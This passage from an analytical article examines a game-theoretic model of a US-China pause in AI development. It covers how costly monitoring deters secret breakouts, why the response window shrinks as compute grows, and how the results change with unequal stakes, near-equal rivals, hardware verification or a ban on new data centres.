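This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, so monitors can take at most about 31 months on average to expose a cheater. Even at that slowest rate, when a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time, monitoring is enough to deter cheating because the cheater risks losing so much.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, and *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. At that level, monitoring can protect a window no shorter than 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months. For a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the 1.5 gained by pausing.

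### Why the window shrinks

The follower is 6 months behind but needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

During the pause, both countries' best models stay the same, but compute doubles every six months, so after two years each country has 16 times as much. Because research has diminishing returns, this makes the follower's own research only four times as fast. A secret programme that starts in month 24 has as far to go as one that starts on the first day, but takes less than half the time. An observer comparing the two countries' models would see no change.

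| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to overtake (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would still choose the pause in month 18 but not in month 24. They could sustain it voluntarily until 18.9 months, when the follower's window falls to 6.89 months. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would choose to continue the pause.

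### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |
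| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would get 45% of control in a race | 25.7 |

In the simulations, shared safety research cuts the risk of a catastrophe during and after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the game, which lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of a pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes breakout less tempting and each country willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The countries would also have to verify the safety research, but the gain remains unless this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

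Unequal stakes matter because the model divides control in a pause the same way as in a race. If the leader would get 55 percent of control, the follower gains less from cooperating and could gain more by breaking out. At 60 percent, the pause can last only 2.9 months. A pause that locks in more of the leader's advantage therefore requires closer monitoring of the follower.

### Near equals

Gan finds that a pause may be harder to sustain between countries of similar strength, because a close rival can overtake sooner. A follower that relies less on copying slows down less as it approaches the leader, and its own research benefits fully from the growth in compute.

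| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Time to overtake at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 | Never starts |

All these followers start six months behind. Deterring the follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

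China may be closer to the middle rows than to the first. In the main example, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. Chinese companies have roughly a tenth of the leader's compute, which in the model gives about 32 percent of the leader's research speed, so the last date would fall between months 2.5 and 8. China's lag of about eight months, rather than six, would push the date back somewhat. The model is too simple to predict a date for the real countries, but its main example probably makes a long pause look more achievable than it is.

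If the two countries are equal in capability as well as compute, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the pause can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. If a breakout had to gain the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, the pause could hold until month 12.4, but if six months were enough, the pause could not start.

This is a problem for Plan A, which would bring the two countries level before a pause of about five years. Even if a country breaking out of the pause had to make all 18 months of progress in Gan's model, from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, a pause between equals could hold for less than two years. The comparison is rough, because Plan A's pause comes at the end of that progress and Gan's at the beginning. Still, bringing the countries level would make a pause more acceptable to China but leave both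 countries less time to respond to a breakout.

Plan A would limit secret cheating by keeping nearly all chips in audited sites, whereas Gan's follower can secretly use its whole growing research programme. A cheater would have to work with hidden chips or expel the auditors, which would be a clear warning. The remaining danger would be an open breakout using the compute built up during the pause, so Plan A includes a way to destroy that compute.

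### How far to trust the model

Gan writes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The result also depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe. The game assumes a race carries a 40 percent risk, but in Gan's own simulations the risk is 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather let the rival win than restart the race, so its threat to restart it would not be credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries would gain so little from cooperating that they would stop within days. More fear of AI therefore does not always make a pause more stable.

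The pause model's monitoring cost covers money and equipment but not exposed secrets, which are the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's model. The pause could not start if the total cost were more than about 74 percent higher, so counting even a moderate loss of security might rule it out. An exposed secret could also break the agreement even if both governments could easily afford the inspectors. The pause model also assumes that every report of cheating is true and public, but a false alarm could restart the race.

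The incentive to cheat also depends on what counts as winning. In Gan's calculations, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months. Once ahead, though, the follower has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Cheating would then benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for a cyberattack before the leader recovered. If only finishing first mattered, this follower would have little reason to cheat, and a pause could last much longer. The leader would find it harder to regain the lead if the follower had nearly equal compute.

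The leader might cheat too. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to an American-style breakout by the leader, even though the leader's compute is also growing. If the follower's response time also shrinks, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Deterrence may also be too low a standard. A government might refuse to sign a treaty under which a breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time, even if its rival had no rational reason to attempt one. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries will pay for would still let 51 percent of breakouts succeed. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring.

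### Verification and the reward for cheating

Aarne and Petrie, who proposed fitting AI chips with guarantee processors, argue that verification lowers the reward for defecting. In Gan's model this is true on average. Monitoring makes a breakout less likely to go unanswered, although one that does is always worth 3.2. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring lowers the expected reward for cheating to 2.5, the same as for complying. By month 24 the same monitoring lowers it only to 2.8, because the cheater needs less time, so cheating again has a higher expected reward than complying.

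Hardware that blocked forbidden training could work better than monitoring alone. If new chips could not run a secret programme's training, they would add little to the programme, so the response window would shrink more slowly. This would work only for chips fitted with the blocking device, and only while nobody could remove it. Aarne and Petrie's claim is strongest for devices that reveal little beyond compliance, because exposed secrets make open conflict more rewarding.

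Governments could also slow the growth of compute, which Gan's model takes as given. Davidson suggests banning new data centres during a slowdown while allowing software to improve. If the deal then collapsed, both countries would need time to build more data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but prefers to let compute grow, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and safer training methods may need more computing power. The MIRI draft restricts research but would track new chips rather than ban them, so the compute available to a country that openly broke the deal could still grow.

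A ban on new data centres would be the most direct way to preserve the response window. But it would also lock in the American advantage in compute, which would give China the same reason to refuse it as any other freeze.
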